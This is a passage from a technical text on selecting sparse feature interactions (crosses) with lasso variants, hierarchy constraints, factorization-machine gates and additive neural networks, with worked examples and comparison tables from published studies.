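A non-zero $\theta_{jk}$ counts against the budgets of both features, so both budgets must be positive. The main effect of feature $j$ could still be zero if $\beta_j^+$ and $\beta_j^-$ were equal, but Bien and colleagues prove that for continuous outcomes this has probability zero when the loss includes a tiny penalty on the squared coefficients. Letting $\theta_{jk}$ and $\theta_{kj}$ differ gives weak hierarchy instead.

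The solution is again soft-thresholding, with different thresholds. For main effects the threshold falls to $\lambda-\alpha_j$, and for crosses it rises to $\lambda+\alpha_j+\alpha_k$, where $\alpha_j$ is zero unless feature $j$ has used up its budget. If neither feature has a main effect, both $\alpha$ terms equal $\lambda$ and the threshold for the cross is $3\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.3$, a pure interaction with $c=0.8$ gets a coefficient of 0.5 from the all-pairs lasso and zero from hierNet.

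### glinternet's overlapping main effects

Lim and Hastie enforce strong hierarchy without an explicit constraint. For two categorical fields, their package glinternet minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert Y-\mu-X_1\beta_1-X_2\beta_2-X_{1:2}\beta_{1:2}\rVert^2+\lambda\big(\lVert\beta_1\rVert_2+\lVert\beta_2\rVert_2+\lVert\beta_{1:2}\rVert_2\big),$$

where $X_{1:2}$ has one column for every combination of values. With more fields, every field and every pair of fields gets its own group.

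Hierarchy follows because the rows and columns of the table $\beta_{1:2}$ need not average to zero. As in functional ANOVA, the table splits into a constant, two main effects and an interaction. When the group lasso selects the table, all these parts are generally non-zero, so the main effects enter the model with the interaction.

The penalty also determines how the main effects are divided between their own groups and the table. Suppose both fields have three levels, and that each main effect and the interaction, taken as vectors, have length 1. The penalty is $2\lambda$ if the two main effects are fitted in their own groups and $\sqrt{3+3}\,\lambda\approx2.45\lambda$ if they are fitted through the table, so the table stays at zero when the data are additive. If there is also an interaction, splitting the main effects between their own groups and the table gives the smallest total penalty,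 about $2.58\lambda$. The interaction then adds only $0.58\lambda$. Without any main effects it would add the full $\lambda$, but not the triple penalty of hierNet. This is consistent with a simulation by Lim and Hastie with 500 rows and 30 continuous features. The two packages did about equally well when the true model was hierarchical, and glinternet had fewer false discoveries when the crosses joined features without main effects.

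### A search through 360 million genetic pairs

Lim and Hastie also tested glinternet on simulated data about rheumatoid arthritis, for which they knew the true interactions. The data covered 3,500 people and 26,801 variables, which form about 360 million pairs. Nearly all the variables were genetic markers with three levels. The true interactions included one between a genetic variable called DR and location A, and another between DR and location C.

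As Lim and Hastie lowered the penalty, two markers entered as main effects, followed by an interaction between neighbouring markers 6881 and 6882. Neither of the true pairs with DR was among these first terms. Marker 6882 is strongly associated with DR, and they conclude that glinternet had effectively selected an interaction with DR. However, marker 6881 has little association with A or C, so at best glinternet found one member of a true pair.

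Ordinary logistic regressions explain the failure. The two true interactions had p-values of 0.48 and 0.66, so no method could have found usable evidence of them in this dataset. The selected interaction had a p-value of 0.025 alone and 0.55 when the regression also contained the two main effects that had entered earlier. The lasso had shrunk those main effects, and the interaction absorbed part of what they left unexplained. Lim and Hastie describe this as a way the penalty helps discover interactions, but it can equally create false ones, because any cross correlated with a shrunken main effect can absorb part of that effect. Hierarchy does not prevent this, because it puts the main effects in the model but does not stop the lasso from shrinking them.

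### Testing each pair against its own features

In *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2026) first examine each pair separately with TripletScan, which regresses the outcome on $x_j$, $x_k$ and $x_jx_k$ and records the p-value of the product. With two binary features, this regression reproduces the mean outcomes of the four groups, so the coefficient of the unstandardised product is the mixed difference of those means. The scan does not credit a cross that only repeats one of its own main effects.

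TripletScan then sorts the p-values and cuts the list at the largest gap between successive log p-values. This always keeps at least one pair. A stricter rule multiplies the $r$-th gap by $r$ and keeps no pairs unless the largest product passes a threshold that independent p-values from pure noise would pass 5% of the time. The full method, uniPairs, fits a variant of the lasso to the remaining crosses and all the main effects. In this variant, no term's coefficient can have the opposite sign to its slope in a regression on that term alone.

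Echarghaoui and Tibshirani compared the methods on simulated data with 80 to 400 features, where the true model had six crosses or none.

| Average over all simulations | glinternet | uniPairs, largest gap | uniPairs, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test variance explained | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| True crosses found | 49% | 20% | 19% |
| False crosses among those selected | 71% | 60% | 20% |
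| Crosses selected | 6,158 | 4.0 | 5.4 |

Glinternet selected 6,158 crosses, which is too many to read, but it found more of the true ones and predicted slightly better. The short lists missed four out of five true crosses. The stricter rule's low share of false crosses is probably partly due to runs that selected no crosses.

On a real HIV drug resistance dataset with 1,005 samples, uniPairs selected four pairs of mutations. All four showed clear interactions in plots of mean resistance, whereas the pairs glinternet selected showed fairly average ones.

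Testing pairs separately works less well when features are correlated. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani prove that if all the features are normal and every two have the same positive correlation, a single true cross gives every pair a non-zero coefficient in its own regression. At a correlation of 0.5, pairs that share one feature with the true cross get 60% of its coefficient, and pairs that share neither get 40%. With enough rows, every pair becomes significant.

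### The case for and against hierarchy

Hierarchy reduces the number of pairs that can enter the model by chance. If 10 of 30 features have main effects, strong hierarchy allows 45 crosses instead of 435. The resulting models also use fewer features. In data on eight fatty acids in olive oils, Bien and colleagues found that models with five coefficients used four of the acids under hierNet and six under the all-pairs lasso.

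Another argument for hierarchy is that a model without it often depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. Suppose the log-odds contain only the term $2\cdot\text{Lyon}\cdot\text{phone}$. If the analyst codes desktop rather than phone as 1, the same predictions require $2\cdot\text{Lyon}-2\cdot\text{Lyon}\cdot\text{desktop}$, which has a main effect for Lyon. Similarly, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani point out that converting a cross of standardised features back to the original units usually creates main effects. A published model can therefore look hierarchical even though the fitting procedure did not enforce hierarchy.

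The main objection to searching for crosses only among features with main effects is that some features matter only in combination. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the outcome is 1 if two fair coin flips differ and 0 otherwise. Knowing one flip leaves the mean outcome at 0.5, so neither flip has a main effect, but together they determine the outcome. The search therefore cannot find this pair.

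Bien and colleagues compared hierNet with the all-pairs lasso on simulated data with 100 rows and 30 features. hierNet predicted better when the true model was hierarchical and worse when it contained only crosses. In a third setting, some features had main effects, but the true crosses involved only features without them. hierNet still predicted better there, because the all-pairs lasso failed to pick out the main effects among the 435 candidate crosses. But the all-pairs lasso found more of the true crosses, so prediction error is a poor guide for an analyst who wants to list the interactions.

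In *LinearPFN*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. They used real social science tables with up to 30 features to simulate 10,000 outcomes that obeyed strong hierarchy. The $F_1$ score below is high only if a method finds most of the true effects and selects few false ones. The AUROC measures how well the method ranks true effects above false ones.

| Method | Enforces hierarchy | $F_1$ of the selected set | AUROC of the ranking |
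|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | No | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| hierNet | Yes | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| glinternet | Yes | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| SuSiE | No | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| LinearPFN | Learned in pretraining | 0.77 | 0.96 |

SuSiE is a Bayesian method that assumes a maximum number of effects, and LinearPFN is a transformer pretrained on data simulated by the same rules as the test data, which gives it an advantage. Even when the true model was hierarchical, the two hierarchical penalties selected effects only modestly better than the plain lasso, and all three penalties selected many false effects. The scores are also weak evidence of how well each method selects crosses, because they include main effects and the median dataset had only one true interaction.

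Pure interactions are hard to detect even for methods that allow them. In a test of *SelectPFN* (2026), another pretrained model for selecting variables, two features affected the outcome only through $\sin(x_3x_4)$. With 800 rows, SelectPFN included them in 36% of datasets, and a second version did so in 52%. An analyst can fit the lasso with and without hierarchy and separately list the pairs that appear only without it. That list will include any pure interactions the lasso finds, but probably also more false pairs.

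### Variables lost before the search begins

Hierarchy can also enter through preprocessing. Many analysts first discard features that have little individual association with the outcome, and this removes both halves of an exclusive-or before the lasso sees them. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, proposes a method called IAIML that scores pairs instead:

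$$\text{score}(a,b)=I(a\text{ and }b;\,y)-\big[\,I(a;\,y)+I(b;\,y)\,\big].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. For the coin flips, the pair provides one bit and each flip alone provides none, so the score is one bit. IAIML divides each numerical feature into four bins before computing the scores. It then either includes the high-scoring features in a search for simple patterns or adds explicit terms for each high-scoring pair to a sparse logistic regression.

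Replacing this score with individual association lowered the mean AUROC over 40 datasets from 0.902 to 0.853. On a synthetic table that hid two interacting pairs among 100 features, IAIML reached 0.960, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. The Explainable Boosting Machine also found the hidden pairs and reached 0.956, even though it fits single features first and then looks for pairs in what remains. On the 24 real datasets, both versions of IAIML were about one point behind the best model. Pure interactions may be uncommon in such data, or too weak to affect accuracy much.

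The score can be positive even when two features act additively, so it does not measure non-additivity. The number of heads in two coin flips is exactly additive, but the pair provides 1.5 bits about it and each flip alone provides 0.5, so the score is 0.5 bits. Two of the four terms that IAIML can add for a pair, the sum and the difference, are also additive. A pair on its list therefore still needs to be checked with a mixed difference. The method also fails when three or more features matter only jointly. All six models in the comparison were close to chance on such a task.

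### Which crosses to offer the lasso

Large tables require screening, and the choice of screen determines which interactions the analyst can find. A table with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs. glinternet can reduce them to about a million by taking the 100 features most associated with the current residuals and crossing each one with all 10,000. Lim and Hastie repeat this at every penalty value. A cross needs only one strong feature to become a candidate, but a pair in which neither feature has an individual effect will usually still be excluded.

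Sampling random subsets of features avoids ranking them by individual association. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) proves that a method based on small random samples of rows and features can recover a sufficiently strong pure interaction. However, the interaction is detectable only in samples that contain both features, which make up about one in a hundred samples if each contains a tenth of the features, chosen uniformly.

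Sparse tables also need a minimum number of joint rows. If the outcome's standard deviation within each group is $\sigma$, a mean over 50 joint rows has a standard error of $0.14\sigma$, and a mean over two rows has one of $0.71\sigma$. The mixed difference is less certain than any of its four group means, so all four groups need enough rows. In the HIV example, Echarghaoui and Tibshirani kept only mutations present in at least 5% of samples, which left 69 of 211. A 5% cutoff would remove nearly every city, film and user from a click table, so a minimum count of joint rows works better there. The minimum belongs in the report, because readers can't otherwise tell a cross that the analyst removed beforehand from one that the lasso set to zero.

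### Scaling rare crosses

Rare crosses are also sensitive to scaling. Suppose one cross occurs in 0.1% of rows and raises the outcome by 2, another occurs in 20% of rows and raises it by 0.05, and each is uncorrelated with the other columns.

| | Rare cross | Common cross |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when present | 2 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the column | 0.032 | 0.40 |
| $c$ for the centred 0/1 column | 0.002 | 0.008 |
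| $c$ for the standardised column | 0.063 | 0.020 |

On 0/1 columns, a penalty of 0.005 keeps the common cross and drops the rare one, although the rare one has 40 times the effect. On standardised columns, a penalty of 0.03 keeps the rare cross and drops the common one. Without standardisation, the lasso mostly drops rare combinations. With standardisation, a cross present in one row out of a million has a $c$ equal to that row's residual divided by 1,000, so a single unusual row can bring the cross into the model, which is another reason to require a minimum count. Dividing each coefficient fitted on standardised columns by its column's standard deviation recovers the effect in the original units.

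glinternet weights each group by the overall size of its columns, so that pure noise would be about equally likely to bring in any group. For categorical fields, every group gets the same weight, since each row has exactly one 1 in a field of three devices and exactly one in a table of 1,500 combinations.

The order of operations matters as well. Bien and colleagues standardise the features before multiplying them, which for binary features with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ changes the cross, apart from its scale, to

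$$(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2-\mu_2)=x_1x_2-\mu_2x_1-\mu_1x_2+\mu_1\mu_2 .$$

Centering the columns before multiplying them hardly changes rare one-hot columns, because their means are already close to zero. For common flags, centering removes much of the main effect that a raw product contains, so the lasso may select different crosses.

### Choosing the penalty and refitting

Most analysts choose the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which picks the value that predicts best on held-out rows. That value is often too low to keep false crosses out of the list. Suppose the 435 crosses of 30 features are all pure noise and their coefficients have a standard error of 0.1. A penalty of 0.1 would let in about 138 of them, and a penalty of 0.3 about one. But the higher penalty also shrinks every true coefficient by 0.3, which harms prediction, so cross-validation tends to choose a lower penalty that lets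 in some false crosses. Alternatively, glinternet can stop after a chosen number of interactions, but then the analyst sets the length of the list, and that length isn't evidence of how many interactions exist. Reporting the order in which crosses enter as the penalty falls is more informative.

After selecting the terms, the analyst can refit them without the penalty. In the example at the start, this would restore the coefficients from 0.6 and −0.1 to 0.9 and −0.4. The refitted model should include the main effects of every selected cross, so that the cross's coefficient does not absorb them. However, crosses that pass a threshold tend to be those whose effects look larger by chance, so refitting on the same rows exaggerates them. Refitting can also be unstable. Stability selection keeps the terms that the lasso selects often across random subsamples. When Schiekiera and colleagues added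 occasional large errors to the outcomes, this method had a much larger average coefficient error because a few of its refits diverged. A small penalty on the squared coefficients would limit this instability.

### P-values after selection

The p-value that statistical software reports for a refitted cross is calculated as if the analyst had chosen the cross before seeing the outcomes. If 435 independent crosses are all noise, the smallest of their p-values has a median of about 0.0016, so an analyst who tests only the best cross will nearly always find it "significant". The value of 0.025 in the genetic example has the same problem, because the pair came from a search of 360 million. *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (2026) similarly warns that choosing interactions and then fitting a model to the same data risks overoptimism.

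The simplest remedy is to select crosses on one half of the rows, then refit and test them on the other half. Each user's rows should all go into the same half, because otherwise the test half is not independent of the first. The p-values for the selected crosses are then valid, once corrected for multiple testing. Splitting makes weak interactions harder to find because each step uses only half the data, and it does not show whether a different split would select the same crosses.

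### Near-duplicate crosses

The list can change even when every cross on it reflects a real pattern. Suppose a table has fields for city, country and language, and nearly all its French speakers in France live in Lyon. The crosses Lyon × French and France × French are then almost the same column. If they were identical, coefficients of (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0, 0.6) would give the same predictions and the same penalty, and the solution returned would depend on the software's algorithm.

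With a correlation of 0.99, the solution is unique but sensitive to small changes in the sample. The next table shows the standardised coefficients at $\lambda=0.3$ for two slightly different samples.

| $c$ for Lyon × French | $c$ for France × French | Coefficient of Lyon × French | Coefficient of France × French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.61 |

Changing one number by 0.02 replaces one cross with the other. The two models make nearly the same predictions on these rows, but their predictions differ for French speakers in Paris, because only the second model applies the effect to them. The data contain few such people and so provide little evidence about which model is right.

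Adding a penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso divides the coefficient roughly equally between two near-duplicate crosses. SuSiE can report a set of columns that probably contains a real effect, without choosing one. LinearPFN gives each term a probability and selects those above one half, so Schiekiera and colleagues warn that two near-duplicates can split the probability and neither is selected. Repeating the lasso on resampled rows would show it switching between the two crosses. An analyst can also look for highly correlated crosses before fitting and report them as one finding, such as "French together with Lyon or France", with the number of rows in which the two crosses differ.

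## Putting sparse crosses inside or beside a neural model

The coefficients of a lasso describe only the lasso's predictions. To describe a neural network with a short list of crosses, researchers train the network to use few pairs, build it only from chosen pairs, or extract pairs from a trained network and give them to a simpler model. The list is less informative if other parts of the model can represent the same interactions as the crosses.

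### Why a lasso on embeddings does not select pairs

A factorization machine has no separate coefficient for each pair that an ordinary lasso could set to zero. The weight of a pair is the inner product of two embeddings, and penalties on embeddings make it exactly zero only when no coordinate is non-zero in both. Suppose Lyon interacts with phone and with evening, but phone and evening do not interact. The embeddings (1, 1) for Lyon, (1, 0) for phone and (0, 1) for evening produce this pattern. The group lasso cannot produce it, because it removes whole embeddings and therefore every pair that involves the feature. The ordinary lasso, applied to the embeddings, removes single coordinates, but only according to their size, regardless of the other features' values in the same coordinate.

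In *Factorization Machines with Regularization for Sparse Feature Interactions*, Atarashi, Oyama and Kurihara (2021) drew random embeddings of length 30 for 200 features and applied both penalties at strengths from 1/128 to 128. Usually, either all 19,900 pairs kept a non-zero weight or none did. A short calculation shows why for the ordinary lasso. A threshold of 1 keeps 32% of the coordinates, and a pair keeps a non-zero weight if at least one of the 30 coordinates is non-zero in both embeddings, so about 96% of the pairs remain. A threshold of 2 keeps 6% of the pairs, and a threshold of 4 almost certainly keeps none.

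The natural alternative is to penalise the sum of $|\langle v_i,v_j\rangle|$ over all pairs, which amounts to a lasso on the crosses themselves. But this requires computing every pair at every training step. Atarashi and colleagues replace it with a penalty that is cheap to compute:

$$\sum_{s=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_i |v_{i,s}|\Big)^2=\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2+2\sum_{i<j}\sum_{s=1}^{k}|v_{i,s}\,v_{j,s}| .$$

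The last sum over $s$ is at least $|\langle v_i,v_j\rangle|$ by the triangle inequality, so the penalty is an upper bound on the intended one. They call it TI, after the inequality. Squaring also makes the threshold depend on the other features. At a strength of 0.25, the values 4, 1 and 1 in one coordinate become 2.67, 0 and 0, while 1, 1 and 1 become 0.4 each. A feature can therefore be set to zero in a coordinate where other features have larger values. A second penalty, CS, squares the sum of the embeddings' lengths and removes whole features.

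In Atarashi and colleagues' synthetic tests, TI was the only penalty that selected the relevant pairs. They also prove that, without the $\lVert v_i\rVert^2$ term and with long enough embeddings, the best solution makes the same predictions as a lasso on the crosses. The embeddings may need one coordinate for every pair, which is 19,900 for 200 features, so the guarantee may not hold for embeddings of ordinary length.

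### One gate for each pair of fields

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *AutoFIS*, multiply each inner product by a learned number called a gate. The pairwise part of the model becomes

$$\sum_{i<j}\alpha_{ij}\,\langle e_i,e_j\rangle ,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of the value present in field $i$. Each gate belongs to a pair of fields, so Criteo needs only 741 of them.

The prediction depends only on the product of the gate and the inner product. A gate of 0.1 with an inner product of 20 adds 2 to the log-odds, and so does a gate of 2 with an inner product of 1. Sharing embeddings between pairs does not fix the scale of the gates. Suppose all gates equal 1, and we multiply every city embedding by 10 and divide the gates of all pairs involving city by 10. No prediction changes, but the gate for city and device is now 0.1, while the gate for device and hour is still 1. This rescaling even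 lowers a lasso penalty on the gates, because it makes some of them smaller.

AutoFIS fixes the scale of each pair's inner product with batch normalisation, subtracting the mean over the current batch of rows and dividing by the standard deviation. The size of a gate is then roughly the standard deviation of what the pair adds to the log-odds. On Avazu, the correlation between gates from different random starts was about 0.86 with normalisation and 0.65 without. Even with normalisation, the size of a gate is not an interaction strength, because the inner products can also contain main effects.

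The gates have their own optimiser, which adds up all the gradient steps so far and soft-thresholds the total. The threshold rises during training, so a pair's gate stays nonzero only if the pair keeps reducing the training error. A standard optimiser trains the other parameters at the same time on the same data. AutoFIS then deletes the pairs whose gates are zero and retrains the model, treating the remaining gates as ordinary weights. Retraining removes the shrinkage, as refitting does after a lasso.

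AutoFIS kept 29% of the pairs on Avazu and 51% on Criteo. The table shows the AUROC for each ingredient.

| Factorization machine | Avazu | Criteo |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.7793 | 0.7909 |
| Random pairs, same number as selected | 0.7781 | 0.7940 |
| Selected pairs, no gates | 0.7811 | 0.7946 |
| Selected pairs with gates | 0.7824 | 0.7971 |
| Selected pairs with gates and normalisation | 0.7831 | 0.7974 |

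On Criteo, even randomly chosen pairs did better than all pairs, and the selected pairs beat the random ones by only 0.0006. Most of the improvement came from having fewer pairs and from the gates in the retrained model. The choice of pairs mattered more on Avazu, but the Criteo results show that better accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that a method found the right pairs.

In a test on synthetic data with six fields and three true pairs, the true pairs received the three largest gates. This is some direct evidence that gates can identify true interactions, but the test had only 15 candidate pairs. On real data, AutoFIS dropped some pairs that predict clicks well by themselves, so a closed gate doesn't mean that a pair is uninformative. Liu and colleagues attribute these omissions to overlap with pairs that AutoFIS kept.

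### Networks built only from chosen pairs

An additive network sums the outputs of small components, each of which receives one feature or one chosen group of features. Features can interact only within a component, so a list of the components covers every interaction the model can represent. An analyst can plot each single-feature component as a curve and each pair component as a heat map.

Enouen and Liu, in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, train an ordinary network on all the features and use it to choose the components of a new network, SIAN. They score each feature with Archipelago, the mixed-difference method of Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu. With their settings, a pair becomes a candidate only if both its features pass a threshold, and a triple only if at least two of its pairs do. They then train SIAN with one small subnetwork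 for each surviving feature or group.

This is strong hierarchy, but it can still include an exclusive-or. Enouen and Liu measure a feature's strength by the square of the output's response to it, so positive and negative responses do not cancel. In an exclusive-or of coin flips, each flip has no average effect on the output, but it can still score highly if the original network has learned the rule.

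The next table compares SIAN with the full network on four of the SIAN paper's seven datasets. The first three rows give the mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last gives the AUROC.

| Dataset | SIAN, single features | SIAN, up to pairs | SIAN, up to five features | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California Housing | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
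| Song Year | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Higgs Boson | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

On Bike Sharing, adding pairs cut the error to about a third of the full network's. Two components, temperature and the pair of hour and working day, explained 84% of the variance. The pair's heat map shows demand peaking at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and holding steady through the afternoon on other days. However, Enouen and Liu conclude from the gap on the two largest datasets, Song Year and Higgs, that these contain important interactions of more than five features. All seven datasets have between 8 and 90 features, far fewer than a one-hot encoded click dataset.

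SIAN fixes its list before the final training, whereas Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues, in *GRAND-SLAMIN’ Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, select components during it. Each component is a soft decision tree, a tree with gradual splits that gradient descent can train. Under strong hierarchy, the model is

$$f(x)=\sum_j z_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k} z_j z_k z_{jk}\,f_{jk}(x_j,x_k),$$

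where every $z$ is a gate that ends at 0 or 1. A pair disappears if either of its features does. For weak hierarchy, $z_j+z_k-z_jz_k$ replaces $z_jz_k$ and equals 1 when at least one of the two features is present.

During training, the gates take values between 0 and 1 so that gradient descent can adjust them, and an additional penalty pushes them toward 0 or 1. Because an open gate ends at exactly 1, it can't shrink while its component grows to compensate, as an AutoFIS gate can. The selection penalty applies to open gates rather than to large effects, so it does not shrink the remaining components.

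GRAND-SLAMIN had the highest median AUROC on six of the eight datasets on which Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with SIAN and GAMI-Net, another additive network with hierarchy. It sometimes needed far fewer features. On Madelon, which has 500, it used 19 under weak hierarchy, while SIAN used 490. Hierarchy did not always reduce the number of features. On Covertype, the model used 34 without hierarchy and all 54 with it. On a bankruptcy dataset, strong hierarchy cut the number from 95 to 7, but the AUROC was 90.5%, against 92.5% under weak hierarchy.

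*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (Hung, Lin and Calhoun, 2025) addresses tables with more features than rows. Its model, SDAMI, relies on "effect footprints", the main effects that an interaction leaves behind when we average over the other features. SDAMI first keeps the features that have some individual effect, then uses a group lasso to divide them into main effects and members of an interaction. It fits a subnetwork for each main effect and one joint subnetwork for the interaction. If four features enter the joint subnetwork, the list of selected features does not show which of their six pairs interact.

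In simulations with 150 rows and 150 features, SDAMI found every relevant feature when the true model had only main effects, about 75% of them when it also had an interaction, and 60% when it was meant to have only interactions. LassoNet, which selects only single features, as LassoFlexNet (2026) does, found 11% in the last case. But the "interaction-only" function was the sum of two terms of the form $e^{\sin x_1+\cos x_2-1}$, a function of $x_1$ times a function of $x_2$. For the uniform inputs in the simulation, main effects account for about 85% of the function's variance, so the test does not show that SDAMI can find pure interactions. Hung and colleagues prove that an exclusive-or leaves no footprint, but they expect such exact cancellation to be rare in practice.

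On real data, the interaction subnetwork raised the explained variance from 27% to 30% in a model of brain responses to 300 images, and from 33% to 51% on a diabetes dataset.

### Crosses taken from a trained network

Banks often need a credit model whose whole logic they can inspect, so Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *DNN2LR*, use a neural network only to find crosses for a logistic regression. Their method starts from the contribution of a feature value in one row, $w\cdot e$, where $e$ is its embedding and $w$ the gradient of the prediction with respect to that embedding. The "interpretation inconsistency" compares this gradient with its average $\bar w$ over all rows that contain the same value:

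$$d=\big((w-\bar w)\cdot e\big)^2 .$$

Suppose Lyon contributes 0.8 in rows with a phone and −0.2 in equally many rows with a desktop. Its average contribution is 0.3, and its inconsistency is 0.25 in every row. If it contributed 0.3 on both devices, the inconsistency would be zero, as it must be in an additive network. The analyst should take the gradient of the log-odds because the network adds its terms on that scale.

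DNN2LR marks the largest 5% of the inconsistencies across all rows and fields. It then counts how often each set of two, three or four fields is marked together in the same row, and keeps the most frequent sets as candidates. It keeps three times as many candidates as there are fields, so 100 fields give 300 candidates out of 4,950 pairs and over 4 million larger sets. A logistic regression learns weights for the candidates, and a greedy search adds each one that improves the AUROC on validation data. However, two fields marked together may not interact with each other. If city interacts with device and age interacts with genre, DNN2LR can mark all four in the same row and make city and age a candidate pair.

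*DNN2LR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the method, tested the inconsistency on two binary inputs. The inconsistency never exceeded 0.0008 for AND and OR, but reached 0.0056 for exclusive-or and 0.032 for its opposite. The low value for AND, a textbook cross, can be correct, because a network can predict AND with additive log-odds that are high only when both inputs are 1. Such a network contains no interaction on the log-odds scale. The values were also noisy, since one of the exclusive-or rows scored only 0.0002.

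On four credit datasets with 132 to 358 fields, the average AUROC was 74.6% for logistic regression without crosses, 76.0% for the neural network and 76.9% for logistic regression with the extracted crosses. AutoCross, which searches for crosses without a network, reached 76.3% and took 10 to 42 times as long.

According to *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020), GLIDER instead detects interactions that recur across a black-box advertising recommender's predictions, then encodes them as explicit features in recommender models. This can improve predictions, which suggests that the recommender had not already made full use of these interactions. The paper identifies false positives as an open problem, because the detector changes features in ways that can produce rows unlike the training data. Tsang and colleagues place GLIDER among the few attempts to interpret interactions in recommenders,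 where most work uses crosses only to improve predictions.

### Attention and a lasso in the same model

ARM-Net, which Cai, Jagadish and colleagues (2021), in *ARM-Net*, developed for database tables, uses attention to decide which fields enter each cross. A unit called an exponential neuron computes

$$y_i=\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}e_j\Big),\qquad w_{ij}=z_{ij}v_{ij},$$

separately for each coordinate of the embeddings $e_j$. The exponential turns a sum into a product, so two fields with non-zero weights form a cross. The attention weights $z_{ij}$ depend on the row and, like TabNet's masks, can be exactly zero. The values $v_{ij}$ are the same for all rows and can be negative. For example, attention weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 with values 1, −2 and 3 give weights of 0.6, −0.8 and 0, so the third field drops out of this cross despite having the largest value.

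Two fields in an exponential neuron can interact even if their weights never change, whereas constant attention in AutoInt produces no interaction before the ReLU. The interaction may still be tiny. If each field alone raises the exponent from 0 to 0.1, it raises the output by 0.105, but the mixed difference is only 0.011 because the exponential function is almost straight over this range. A neuron that selects two fields may therefore act almost additively.

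ARM-Net ranks the fields in two ways. The global ranking sums $|v_{ij}|$ over the neurons, and the ranking for a single row sums the weights $w_{ij}$. Neither shows how a cross affects the prediction, because the crosses (256 of them on Criteo) pass through a further neural network that can discard or recombine them.

Replacing this network with a linear layer and a lasso penalty would put both kinds of explanation in one model. The analyst would standardise the crosses, for the same reason AutoFIS normalises its inner products, and treat the coordinates of each cross as one group. Both explanations would then refer to the same crosses and rows. In this invented example, each cross has one coordinate and selects two fields.

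| Cross | Attention weights of the two fields | Coefficient of the standardised cross |
|---|---|---|
| City × device | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Age × genre | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hour × device | 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.6 |

Ranking the crosses by the smaller of their two attention weights would put city and device first, although that cross has no effect on the prediction, and would put hour and device, the cross that contributes most, last. If the two explanations came from separate models, they might disagree only because the models had learned different things. Within one model, the disagreement shows that attention selects the inputs of a cross while the coefficient determines how much the output depends on it. Both lists still need purifying, because each cross also carries main effects.

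### The part of the prediction that the list leaves out

Many click models, such as Wide&Deep, add the output of a deep network to that of their crosses. DeepFM does the same with a factorization machine and a deep network. Cai and colleagues also tested ARM-Net+, which adds a separate deep network to ARM-Net. The addition raised the AUROC from 0.955 to 0.959 on MovieLens, but only from 0.8086 to 0.8090 on Criteo. The deep part can contribute a lot to the predictions even when it improves accuracy only slightly, because it may model effects that the crosses would otherwise capture.

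A direct measure compares the full output $f$, in log-odds, with the part that comes from the listed features and crosses:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-f_{\text{explained}})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

The analyst first adds a constant to $f_{\text{explained}}$ so that its mean matches that of the whole output. The measure is 1 if the list accounts for the whole output, 0 if it does no better than a constant, and negative if it does worse.

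Three hypothetical models share the same list, in which Lyon adds 1, phone adds 1 and their cross adds 2. The models differ only in what the deep part adds when Lyon and phone occur together. The four combinations of these features are equally common.

| Deep part adds | Output for neither, Lyon only, phone only, both | Mixed difference | Share explained by the list | Share explained by the best additive fit |
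|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 1, 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| −1.5 | 0, 1, 1, 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| +1.5 | 0, 1, 1, 5.5 | 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The cross has a coefficient of 2 in all three models. In the second, the deep part cancels most of it, and an additive function without the cross would describe the output better than the list does. In the third, the deep part duplicates the cross, making the interaction much stronger than the coefficient indicates. The list still explains 91% of the variance in the third model, so a high share of explained variance does not confirm any single coefficient. The last column is a useful comparison because main effects alone often account for most of the output.

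Training does not prevent the crosses and the deep part from duplicating or cancelling each other, because the error depends only on their sum. Penalising the crosses but not the deep part even favours fitting interactions in the deep part. AutoFIS may show this effect. With the same optimiser settings on Criteo, it kept 51% of the pairs in a factorization machine but only 28% in DeepFM. The deep network was probably modelling some of the dropped pairs, so a closed gate in DeepFM does not show that the interaction is absent from the model.

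Some designs train the additive part first and then fit a deep network to its errors. This makes the network less likely to cancel a listed cross, but if the lasso shrinks a true effect of 0.9 to a coefficient of 0.6, the network can still add the remaining 0.3. An analyst can correct the list afterwards by applying functional ANOVA to the whole output, which combines both parts' contributions to each pair. ARM-Net doesn't provide an $f_{\text{explained}}$ because its crosses enter another network, so the analyst has to fit a linear function of the crosses to the log-odds on some rows and compute the measure on others.

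### What a successful rebuild proves

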